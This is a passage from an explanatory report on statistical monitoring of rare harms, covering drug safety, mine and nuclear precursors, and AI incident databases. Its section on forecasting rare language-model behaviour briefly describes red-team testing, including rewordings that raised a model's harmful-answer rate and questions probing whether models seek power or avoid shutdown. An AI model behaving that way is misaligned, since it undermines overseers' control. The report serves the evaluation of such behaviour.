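*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared European health records with the World Health Organization's database of voluntary reports. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) tried two designs on the records of British family doctors.

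| Data | Comparison | First alarm | Time before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European health records | Heart attack rates on and off the drug | July–September 2000 | About 4 years |
| British family doctors' records | Each patient's drug use before the event and at earlier times | By May 2001 | 3 years 4 months |
| British family doctors' records | Patients with and without an event, all of whom had used the drug | By May 2002 | 2 years 4 months |
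| Voluntary reports | Disproportionality analysis | October–December 2004 | None |

The voluntary reports failed because hardly anyone made them until Vioxx was notorious. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported to the WHO database, 93% had happened before the drug was withdrawn but were reported afterwards. The disproportionality score peaked in 2006 and again in 2008, when nobody was taking Vioxx, so a monitor who saw only the dates of the reports would have thought the harm was increasing rapidly.

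The four-year lead from the European records is probably an overestimate. The estimated risk was 4.5 times normal in late 2000 and later settled at around twice normal. Patadia and colleagues note that their method did not correct for other differences between patients, so bias may have helped set off the early alarm. They also estimate that real monitors would have waited six months to a year for the data.

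The British results show how much of the delay was simply a wait for more cases. In the comparison between patients, the estimated increase in risk was 48% after two years and 46% after three. Only the margin of error changed. After two years it still included no increase at all, and after three it did not. (The researchers used ordinary 95% intervals at each of five dates, which makes no allowance for repeated looks.)

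These alarms might not have led to an earlier withdrawal. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received a trial in which 0.5% of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against 0.1% on another painkiller, naproxen. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) recounts that the difference was attributed to naproxen protecting the heart. The warning was added to the label in April 2002. Another alarm based on a comparison with naproxen would have been explained the same way. A comparison with a different painkiller, diclofenac, would have been more useful. A later analysis of the American claims included one, and its results were consistent with those of Brown and colleagues.

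### The objection from hindsight

The researchers in all these studies knew which harm to look for. Someone monitoring Vioxx in 1999 would have had thousands of possible side effects to choose from, and watching each additional one would have meant a higher alarm threshold and a longer delay before detection.

The hindsight objection is weaker than it sounds for Vioxx, because the 2000 trial had already pointed to heart attacks. In *Sequential Testing Working Group Report*, written for the FDA, Cook, Tiwari and colleagues (2011) recommend sequential tests when earlier trials, voluntary reports or similar drugs have already suggested a risk. In Shipman's case, any monitor would have tracked deaths, but he was singled out for testing only in hindsight. A real system would have had to monitor every family doctor in the country, and with the stricter threshold this requires, the alarm might not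 have sounded in 1985.

A good way to test for hindsight is to run the same alarm on outcomes that the product could not have affected. Brown and colleagues used only two such outcomes, too few to judge the false-alarm rate well. Schuemie and colleagues used 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, to check two ways of monitoring the 2009 swine flu vaccine. Comparing vaccinated people with patients from the previous year often gave badly wrong results, which tended to make the vaccine look harmful. The error almost disappeared when they compared each vaccinated person's weeks after the injection with that person's other weeks. Correcting for this kind of error changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks at the data.

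More data does not remove such errors. Suppose a comparison is typically off by about 20% in either direction for reasons unrelated to chance. A true rise of 50% will then never stand out by more than about two standard deviations, even with a billion conversations. An AI company could measure this error in its own data by tracking complaints that a model update shouldn't affect, such as complaints about billing. If those also rise after an update, the problem is probably in the reporting.

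Sequential tests can give the wrong answer even on past records where the right answer is known. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health plans that works with the CDC, tried its tests on an old whooping cough vaccine known to cause more seizures than its replacement. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that the old vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, most likely because the health plans were getting better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse.

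### Alarms for machine-learning models

Machine learning researchers usually test alarms by training a model, changing the data at a known moment and counting how many predictions the model makes before the alarm goes off. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested a betting method this way. For each new case, the method ranks the model's error among its errors on a reference set. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and bets on unusual ranks make no money on average. If the alarm is set to go off when the bets reach 100 times the starting stake, the chance that it ever goes off without a change in the data is at most 1%.

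The researchers compared WATCH with an existing method that tracks the model's failures directly. They used data on medical spending, bike hire and superconductors, and repeated each test 200 times. The table gives the average number of cases between a harmful change and the alarm.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever a false alarm | Direct tracking, same guarantee | WATCH, one false alarm per 20,000 cases | Direct tracking, same guarantee |
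|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times as fast under the strict guarantee, but most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed an occasional false alarm. An older betting method was about as fast as WATCH throughout. Unlike that method, WATCH can adjust to harmless changes in the model's inputs. On the medical data, the older method raised an alarm when the mix of patients changed without harming the predictions, and WATCH did not.

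That ability could be a drawback for slow harms. If a chatbot gradually attracts more vulnerable users, a monitor that adjusts for this change may not raise an alarm as the average rate of harm rises. A later revision of the paper added an assumption missing from the original proof, that new cases may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. Data with a steady trend or long conversations could easily violate this assumption.

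WATCH requires the right answer for every case soon after the prediction, and companies rarely have it. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. They use cases with known answers to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, then track the share of new cases above it. The second model can be quite bad at predicting the size of an error, as long as it roughly separates large errors from small ones.

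In more than 7,000 artificial shifts across four datasets, the method caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The method caught a smaller share of real shifts. The researchers trained models to predict income in one American state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 2% of its alarms were false.

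Its guarantee against false alarms depends on the second model wrongly flagging no more cases after the shift than before. Missed harms are the bigger worry, because the second model receives only the inputs. If the same kinds of people ask the same kinds of questions and the answers get worse, it cannot detect the change. A classifier applied to both questions and answers would do better, but only for harms it had been trained to recognise.

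These delays of a few hundred cases don't carry over to rare harms, because the experiments changed the data enough to affect a large share of predictions. For a harm that rises from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000 conversations, the formula gives a delay of 4.4 months, or about 4.4 million conversations, even if the company records every case. Prinster and colleagues list the monitoring of large general-purpose models and AI agents as future work. The 2026 method of Zhou and colleagues already works on raw text, but it has the same weakness with rare harms.

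### Watching thousands of streams

A company that tracks 50 harms in 20 groups of users has 1,000 streams to watch. If it used the threshold of 4.79 for each stream, it could have around eight false alarms a month. To get back to one false alarm in ten years across all streams, it can add ln 1,000, or 6.9, to every threshold. In the 10-to-15 example, this lengthens the delay from 4.4 months to 10.8, or about two and a half times as long for a thousand times as many streams.

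The company can do better if it is willing to tolerate some false alarms as long as they remain a small share of the total. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced this standard, the false discovery rate, in 1995. A version for betting evidence works as follows. With m streams and a tolerated share q of false alarms, the company finds the largest number k such that k streams each have winnings of at least

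**m / (kq)**

times their starting stake, and investigates those k. With 1,000 streams and a 10% tolerance, one rising stream on its own needs 10,000 times its stake, which takes about 8.5 months. If 50 streams are rising together, each needs only 200 times its stake, which takes about 4.9 months. The guarantee holds even when the streams are related, as complaints about one chatbot from different groups of users would be. But it applies to bets that all started on a fixed date, so a company can't simply plug in a CUSUM total that keeps resetting.

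Neither method helps if the baselines are wrong. A news story about chatbots could raise complaints in hundreds of streams in the same week, and each increase would look like a newly detected harm. Disproportionality analysis cancels out a surge that affects all streams equally, but it would also cancel out a real rise in harm that did the same.

Someone then has to investigate the alerts. The Vaccine Safety Datalink has run sequential tests on new vaccines since 2005. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) report that some of its false signals had preventable causes, which the network fixed, but that others will occur in any such system. Its investigators had to read patients' charts to find out which alerts were real. For a chatbot, that means reading the conversations behind each alert, and a company with 1,000 streams needs enough people to do it.

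## Whether minor events predict severe ones

Alarm rules are slow to detect a rise in severe harm because severe cases are few. Suppose a chatbot contributes to an average of one hospital admission a month, and that rises to 1.5. By the earlier formula, the company needs about 44 months to detect the rise. If it also sees 30 milder cases a month, and those rise by half as well, it can detect the rise in milder cases in about six weeks.

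Counting mild cases saves time only if they rise along with the severe ones. A precursor is a minor event or near miss that people believe shares its causes with a severe one. If that belief is wrong, counting precursors can take longer to detect an increase in severe cases than counting the severe cases themselves. Safety engineers have argued about whether minor events predict severe ones for more than ninety years, mostly using data from factories, mines and power stations.

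### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, studied tens of thousands of accident reports and proposed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also believed that minor and major accidents generally have the same causes, so a firm that prevented the minor ones would prevent the major ones too.

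Later counts gave quite different ratios. Frank Bird reviewed 1.7 million reports in 1966 and found 10 minor injuries and 600 near misses for each serious injury. British figures from the mid-1990s gave 207 major injuries and 2,754 minor ones for each death. A 1991 study of confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Nobody can recheck Heinrich's figures because the files are lost.

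For detection, the ratio of minor to severe events can be 10 to 1 or 300 to 1, as long as it stays the same over time. The confined-space figure is more worrying because it suggests the ratio depends on the kind of work. If a chatbot's users moved from homework questions to medical ones, severe harm could rise a good deal with little change in the number of minor complaints.

The dispute about causes is harder to settle. According to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), the safety writer Fred Manuele argued that deaths often occur without warning from minor incidents. Some studies have found that minor and severe accidents have different causes, and others that they have the same ones. Both results are plausible. As an example of different causes, handing out gloves could halve the number of cut fingers in a warehouse but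 wouldn't stop a forklift from crushing someone.

A 2010 study of the oil and gas industry reported that minor accidents had fallen significantly, but deaths had stopped falling five to eight years earlier. It attributed the plateau in deaths to the industry's focus on minor accidents. Anyone who tracked only minor accidents would have thought the work was still getting safer.

### A test on American mines

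Yorio and Moore tested the triangle using 2000–2012 data from 27,446 American mines. They asked whether a mine with more incidents of a given kind in one year was more likely to have a death the next. The table shows how much each additional incident multiplied the odds of a death.

| Incident in the previous year | On its own | After allowing for hours worked and other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
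| Injury with days lost or restricted work | 1.10 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (no clear effect) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Mines with a death had averaged ten times as many lost-time injuries the year before as other mines, but only about twice as many per hour worked. Most of this apparent warning came from differences in hours worked, because large mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths.

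American law requires mines to report certain dangerous events, such as roof falls, explosions and fires, even when nobody is hurt. Per hour worked, such events without injury were nearly seven times as common in mines that later had a death as in other mines. They still had a small effect after the adjustment, while ordinary injuries did not. Events that could have killed someone therefore seem to predict deaths better than events that did a little damage.

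The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore divided injuries by severity. In the table, injuries that needed only medical treatment predicted deaths slightly better than injuries that cost days of work, the reverse of the expected order. When they instead added up all the days lost at each mine, the expected order returned. Mines that lost more than 100 days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, after allowing for hours worked, and mines that lost 16 or fewer had no higher odds than mines that lost none.

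*Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a later analysis of the same official records, also found that less severe incidents could predict deaths in a subsequent year, with significant caveats. But for an alarm to work, the number of roof falls at a mine must rise before its risk of a death does, and these results don't show that. A badly run mine will have more roof falls and more deaths than a well-run one every year, which alone would produce a correlation even if neither number ever changed. Yorio and Moore also tried shorter gaps, such as a month, and found no effect for any kind of incident, because nearly all the monthly counts were zero.

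### Scoring events by how close they came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats some minor events as more informative than others. It set up its precursor programme in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. For each event, its analysts estimate the probability that the reactor core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power. Both emergency generators fail in 1 of every 1,000 such events, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 of 10. Multiplying these gives the event a score of 1 in 10,000, even if both generators actually started immediately. If one generator was out for repair and the other fails 1 time in 50, the score rises to 1 in 500. When equipment is broken but nothing else happens, analysts calculate how much the breakdown raised the probability of core damage while it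 lasted.

According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if it carries at least a 1 in a million probability of core damage. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 for an important precursor and 1 in 1,000 for a significant one. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, describes a typical year in which plants filed 165 event reports and screening removed 141. Nine of the other 24 were precursors, and an inspection finding added a tenth.

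The programme found 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, but two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, which makes the total very noisy. For detecting a change in total risk, the 74 precursors provide no more information than about five equally serious ones would. A plain count uses all 74 but gives a near-disaster the same weight as a faulty fan controller.

Hunter reports no rising trend in precursors overall or in any subgroup. Yet 16 precursors in the last three years involved emergency generators, which ties the programme's record. The trend test covers ten years and can easily miss a recent rise. A running total such as CUSUM would probably be better at detecting one.

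The programme has two advantages that AI companies lack. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes compliance with the reporting law as "virtually absolute", because the NRC keeps inspectors at every plant and penalties are severe. Nuclear engineers also know most of the ways a core can be damaged, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how a conversation with a chatbot leads to a suicide. Even with these advantages, analysts in 1990 identified 28 precursors and a further 53 potentially significant events, and those 53 were either impractical to analyse or lacked sufficient information.

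Even with these advantages, the NRC struggled to keep its measure constant. It found 63 precursors in 1987, but only 33 of them met the 1-in-a-million threshold it introduced that year. It also changed its reporting rules, screening and reactor models several times. Sattison therefore warns against using the programme's reports to judge overall trends in risk.

The scores are also very hard to check. The precursors of 1969–1979 implied a rate of severe core damage of 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years, and those of 1980–1981 implied 0.16. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years over four decades without such an accident. By the rule of three, this puts a 95% upper limit on the rate of about 0.75 per 1,000. That is enough to show that the older estimate is too high for later plants, but there are too few reactor-years to test the newer one.

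### Extrapolating from close calls

For some near misses, we can measure how close they came to disaster, and extreme value theory can use those measurements to estimate how often the disaster itself will happen. For a very wide range of quantities, the most extreme values follow one of a few standard patterns. An analyst can fit such a pattern to the most extreme values on record and extend it to values more extreme than any recorded. Engineers use this method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of river levels.

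At a road junction, a natural measure is the time between one car leaving a spot and another car reaching it from the side. Suppose a camera records 1,000 gaps under three seconds, 100 under two seconds and 10 under one second. The count falls tenfold with each second, so if the pattern continues, there should be about one gap of zero, which is a crash.

Researchers can compare such an estimate with police records of crashes at the same junction. A short recording will contain few very close calls, so an estimate based on it will be imprecise.

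Close calls are far more common than crashes, so the method could save years of waiting for crashes, but it assumes that crashes happen the same way as close calls, only with less margin. In most close calls, the driver is paying attention and brakes. If many crashes involve drivers who are asleep or looking at a phone, the number of close calls may be a poor predictor of those crashes. Heinrich's critics made much the same point about minor and severe accidents.

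### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models. It addresses the problem that a model can pass a test of 1,000 queries and still fail when millions of people use it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get 999 refusals and then an answer containing dangerous instructions. The probability of such an answer can therefore measure how close a model is to failing, even if every answer in the test was safe.

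The researchers call the chance that a particular query produces the behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score:

**score = −ln(−ln p)**

The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 when p is one in a million, −1.5 when p is 1% and 0.4 when p is 50%. Extreme value theory suggests that on this scale the top end of the distribution should follow a straight line:

**ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b**

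The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Because high scores are rare, a is negative. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n, which gives

**s = −(ln n + b) / a**

and then convert s back into a probability.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the line is straight, it falls by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

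| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Worst query's p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 26% |

A company that tested 1,000 queries and found none that produced the behaviour more than 1% of the time should expect its first million queries to include one that produces it about a quarter of the time.

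Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across a wider set of tests on four models, 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were that close. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake for safety, and the method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

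The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The line depends on only ten points, so one unusual query can change its slope a lot.

Most of these tests also measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled hundreds of answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their average error was only about 50%, and they correctly predicted three times in four whether the worst query's p would exceed one half.

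In an experiment closer to ordinary use, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as those that turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. The researchers acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

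For diffuse harms, the worst query matters less than the total harm across all queries. A million queries that each carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer will produce about ten bad answers, though none is especially dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer in a whole deployment. When forecasting from 1,000 test queries, they were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

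### Cheaper estimates of very small probabilities

Sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled from a version of the model they had deliberately made unsafe, which gives harmful answers much more often, and then corrected for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

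Their results also show that a model can answer a request harmlessly once and still give a harmful answer if asked many times. They put 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave its most likely answer to each, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

For probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, even the specialised methods are unreliable. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several on very small models, where the estimates could be checked. Methods that search for inputs triggering the behaviour often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method based on the model's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method was often more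 accurate, but the method based on internal activity did better when they penalised underestimates heavily. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

### Growth in use and changes in the system

These forecasts assume that future use will resemble the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test and "deployment" queries from the same source. Angell and colleagues took 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split them at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of queries in the test. The forecasts can predict what happens when exposure grows, but not whether a model update will raise the rate or a different kind of user will arrive.

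Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the request 25 times without trying to trick Phi-4, and Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to the riskiest version 19% of the time. If a risky phrasing became popular, a forecast based on earlier queries would be badly out of date.

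Repeating the same measurements can still help the company detect a change. It could run a fixed set of queries on every new version of its model and check whether the elicitation probabilities had risen, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. To notice changes in its users, it would need a fresh sample of real queries each month. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during live use as a running measure of how close a model is to misbehaving. These methods work only for harms visible in a single answer. A harm that builds up over fifty conversations has no single query to test, and Angell and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work.

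### When a precursor count is worth monitoring

The arithmetic of small rises gives a rough test. Suppose minor events are N times as common as severe ones, and a share f of them have the same cause as the severe ones. If that cause becomes more common and nothing else changes, the monthly information in the minor count is about

**N × f²**

times the information in the severe count. Monitoring the precursor is faster only if this is greater than 1. With 30 minor cases for each severe one, at least 18% of them must share its cause. With 300, 6% is enough.

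If only 10% of the 30 minor cases share the cause, N × f² is 0.3, and detecting the rise takes about three times as long with the minor count as with the severe count. But if reviewers can pick out the 3 relevant cases each month and count only those, the delay falls from 44 months to about 15. So sorting minor events by how they could have become severe, as the NRC does, usually helps more than collecting more of them.

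Usually, f is unknown. A company can estimate it by identifying which minor events preceded past severe cases, then checking whether the same events preceded later ones. With only a handful of severe cases, the estimate will be poor. Self-driving-car companies, which record disengagements, have more data, and so do AI developers that find mild misbehaviour in their logs before a serious incident.

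A precursor can also stop predicting severe harm once people act on it. If a company trains its chatbot to avoid the mild behaviour, the count of mild cases will fall whether or not severe harm does, as minor accidents fell in the oil industry while deaths did not. The company should then find another precursor, or at least stop treating a low count as evidence that severe harm is rare. Either way, it should keep an alarm on the severe cases. Splitting the allowed false alarms between the two alarms only slightly delays detection by a good precursor.

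## AI incident databases compared with mandatory records

People outside AI companies learn about most harmful events, minor or severe, from the news. Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, count the events reported in news stories. For self-driving cars, researchers can check such a count against a fuller record, because California requires companies to report the cars' collisions.

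### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors merge all the reports about one event into a single numbered incident. The numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new incidents for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026).

Atherton, an editor of the database, warns against treating such numbers as a measure of how often harm occurs. After seeing reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 incidents in the 2026 batch's political category concern Kosovo. Without that search, the category would have been less than half the size.

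The OECD monitor finds incidents automatically. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then screen about 1,000 AI-related events a day for incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the number kept each day. By September 2026, it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards, roughly nine times as many as the AI Incident Database, which draws on much the same kind of source.

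The OECD switched to using language models to label incidents in November 2024 and has been relabelling its older entries to match. Until it finishes, a rise in recorded incidents after the switch could come from the new method alone, just as the 1993 jump in reported AIDS cases came from a wider definition of the disease.

The OECD also notes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share can fall without AI getting safer, because AI news also includes stories about new products and share prices. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* has a similar limitation because it sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even as its cases increase, if other themes grow faster.

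### Why slow harms rarely make the news

The OECD's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so a slow harm can qualify. But the OECD's monitor is likely to miss such a harm because of how it groups articles. The software adds articles to an incident for four days, to catch the peak of coverage. A slow harm may have no such peak, producing one story in March and another in September, and the software will probably treat the second story as a separate event.

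Atherton's 2026 batch has 11 incidents in which chatbots put people at risk, and at least eight of them involve an attack, a killing, a suicide or a suicide attempt. One entry alleges that GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before he tried to kill himself. The delusions presumably grew over many conversations, but the entry has a single date, 28 March 2025. If he had become more deluded but not attempted suicide, there would probably have been no news story. Five of the 148 entries involve harms from pricing, hiring and layoffs, which tend to build up over many small decisions.

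An incident can also be almost any size. A Canadian woman's loss of $14,000 to a fake celebrity investment scheme counts as one incident, and so does a Taiwanese scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that the chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. If each image counted as an incident, Grok would have produced more incidents in under twenty minutes than the whole AI Incident Database contains.

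Booth reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that Atherton attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. Coverage could also fade as a harm becomes familiar. Atherton worries about present harms turning into "background noise".

MIT runs a tracker that adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. Language models read the reports on each incident and rate 13 kinds of harm from negligible to catastrophic. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* states that because the scale rates individual incidents, it does not capture diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as job losses from AI. Better models would not solve this, because the current models' ratings already match experts' ratings about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other. Adding up the ratings would not solve it either, because most of the small events never enter the database.

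### Nowcasting and the other corrections

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tried to correct these counts with methods from epidemiology. The team includes Sean McGregor, of the organisation that runs the AI Incident Database, and Simon Mylius, who helped build the MIT tracker. The researchers estimate how many recent incidents are still missing because of reporting delays, divide the count by a measure of exposure, and remove the part that rises and falls with media attention. They then assign each month to one of six phases.

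| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No incidents on record |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion | Incidents growing faster than use |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A high, steady rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, with little harm |

Epidemiologists call the correction for delay nowcasting. Suppose a database usually records 20% of a month's incidents by the end of that month, 50% a month later, 80% after two months and all of them after three. At the end of June, it might look like this:

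| Month | Recorded so far | Share usually recorded by now | Estimated final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| April | 8 | 80% | 10 |
| May | 6 | 50% | 12 |
| June | 3 | 20% | 15 |

The recorded counts fall every month, but the estimates rise. The June estimate is uncertain, because one fewer report would make it 10. A rise would first appear in the newest months, when nowcasting is least reliable.

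Nowcasting assumes that reporting delays stay the same. If journalists start covering a harm more quickly, three early reports no longer imply fifteen incidents. Nowcasting also estimates only the incidents that the database will eventually record, so it misses those that nobody ever reports.

In the self-driving-car data, the mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay curve with a median of about 17 days, so a small number of very late reports must account for most of that mean.

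### The test on self-driving cars

Abraham and colleagues had 75 self-driving-car incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with 565 news reports about them. They compared these with 793 collision reports that companies had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV had more than ten times as many cases, even though the database covered a longer period and other states as well. The comparison ran from January 2019 to February 2025, which the paper counts as 85 months. (There are only 74 months between those dates, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

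The database's monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123 with monthly collisions, which means they accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Allowing for a two-month delay in news reports raised the correlation only to 0.199, which could still be due to chance.

Small numbers partly explain the weak correlation. If the database had contained a random tenth of California's collisions, the correlation would have been only about 0.4 to 0.5, assuming that the number of collisions typically varied by four to six from month to month. The actual correlation was much lower, so the choice of which events to cover must also have mattered.

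The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time. Matching labels at random would have given 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Agreement between the database and the DMV record, corrected for chance, is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. This comparison is a little unfair to the database because it had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were classed as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase the DMV record never entered. In the other 39 months, the two agreed 13 times, or a third of the time, when chance would have given about a fifth. That agreement is better, but still too weak for a regulator to rely on.

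Abraham and colleagues looked for change points using an algorithm called PELT, which splits a series into stretches with different averages. Each extra split must improve the fit by more than a set penalty, which keeps the algorithm from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. PELT found five change points in the DMV record and three in the database. Two appeared in both, in February 2021 and November 2024.

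Even those two matches may be luck. Every change point in both records falls a multiple of five months after January 2019, which suggests that the software tested for changes only at five-month intervals. With so few possible dates, at least two matches would occur by chance about one time in five.

One change the database missed came in October 2023, when Cruise, one of the two companies with the most collisions, suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database, however, recorded slightly more self-driving-car incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute this increase to a burst of media coverage, although it could easily be due to chance.

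The two kinds of record also differ in what they count as an incident. Of the three self-driving-car incidents with the highest severity rating, one involved a navigation app's directions during a wildfire, and another was an allegation that Tesla had misdescribed its software. No collision register would include either. Fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 got lower ratings because the severity scale measured effects on national security.

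Based on California's mileage figures, there were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles from December 2020 to November 2024, or 1.67 per million. The raw count was flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, enough to halve it over the four years. But the p-value was 0.274, which means that if the true rate had not changed, chance would still produce a trend at least this steep, in either direction, about 27% of the time.

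Abraham and colleagues think the falling rate suggests that the number of incidents is due to more driving rather than worsening safety. They may be right, but the same data can't rule out a 50% rise in the rate. The rate also compares incidents from several states with miles driven only in California.

### When did deepfakes take off?

No regulator keeps a mandatory record of deepfakes, and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues therefore used proxies for exposure and media attention to analyze 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure by counting the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub gave to eight face-swapping and voice-cloning tools, halving each star's weight every two years. They estimated media attention from Google searches for "deepfake". They predicted each month's incidents from these two measures and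 a time trend, then ran PELT on the difference between the actual and predicted numbers.

The raw count stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted series rose in March 2022, about a year before the surge, and its average stayed above the old level for the remaining 43 months. A year's warning would be very valuable if a monitor could have had it at the time.

PELT, however, used the whole series up to September 2025, and it placed a break in March 2022 because of the data from the next three and a half years. With a lower penalty, it divided the series into more segments, and their raw counts show how little evidence of a change there was in March 2022: 0.3 incidents a month until September 2021, 0.7 until the end of 2022, and 6.7 after that.

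A CUSUM designed to detect the rise from 0.3 to 0.7, with one false alarm in ten years, would take about 25 months to do so by the first-order formula, or about 11 months with the refinement. On average, it would therefore have raised an alarm between September 2022 and late 2023, at best a few months before the surge became obvious from the raw count.

The date of the break also depends on the settings.

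| Settings | Start of the higher level |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with stars losing half their weight in 24 months | March 2022 |
| Stars losing half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| 24 months again, in a separate check | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty, allowing more breaks | January 2023 |

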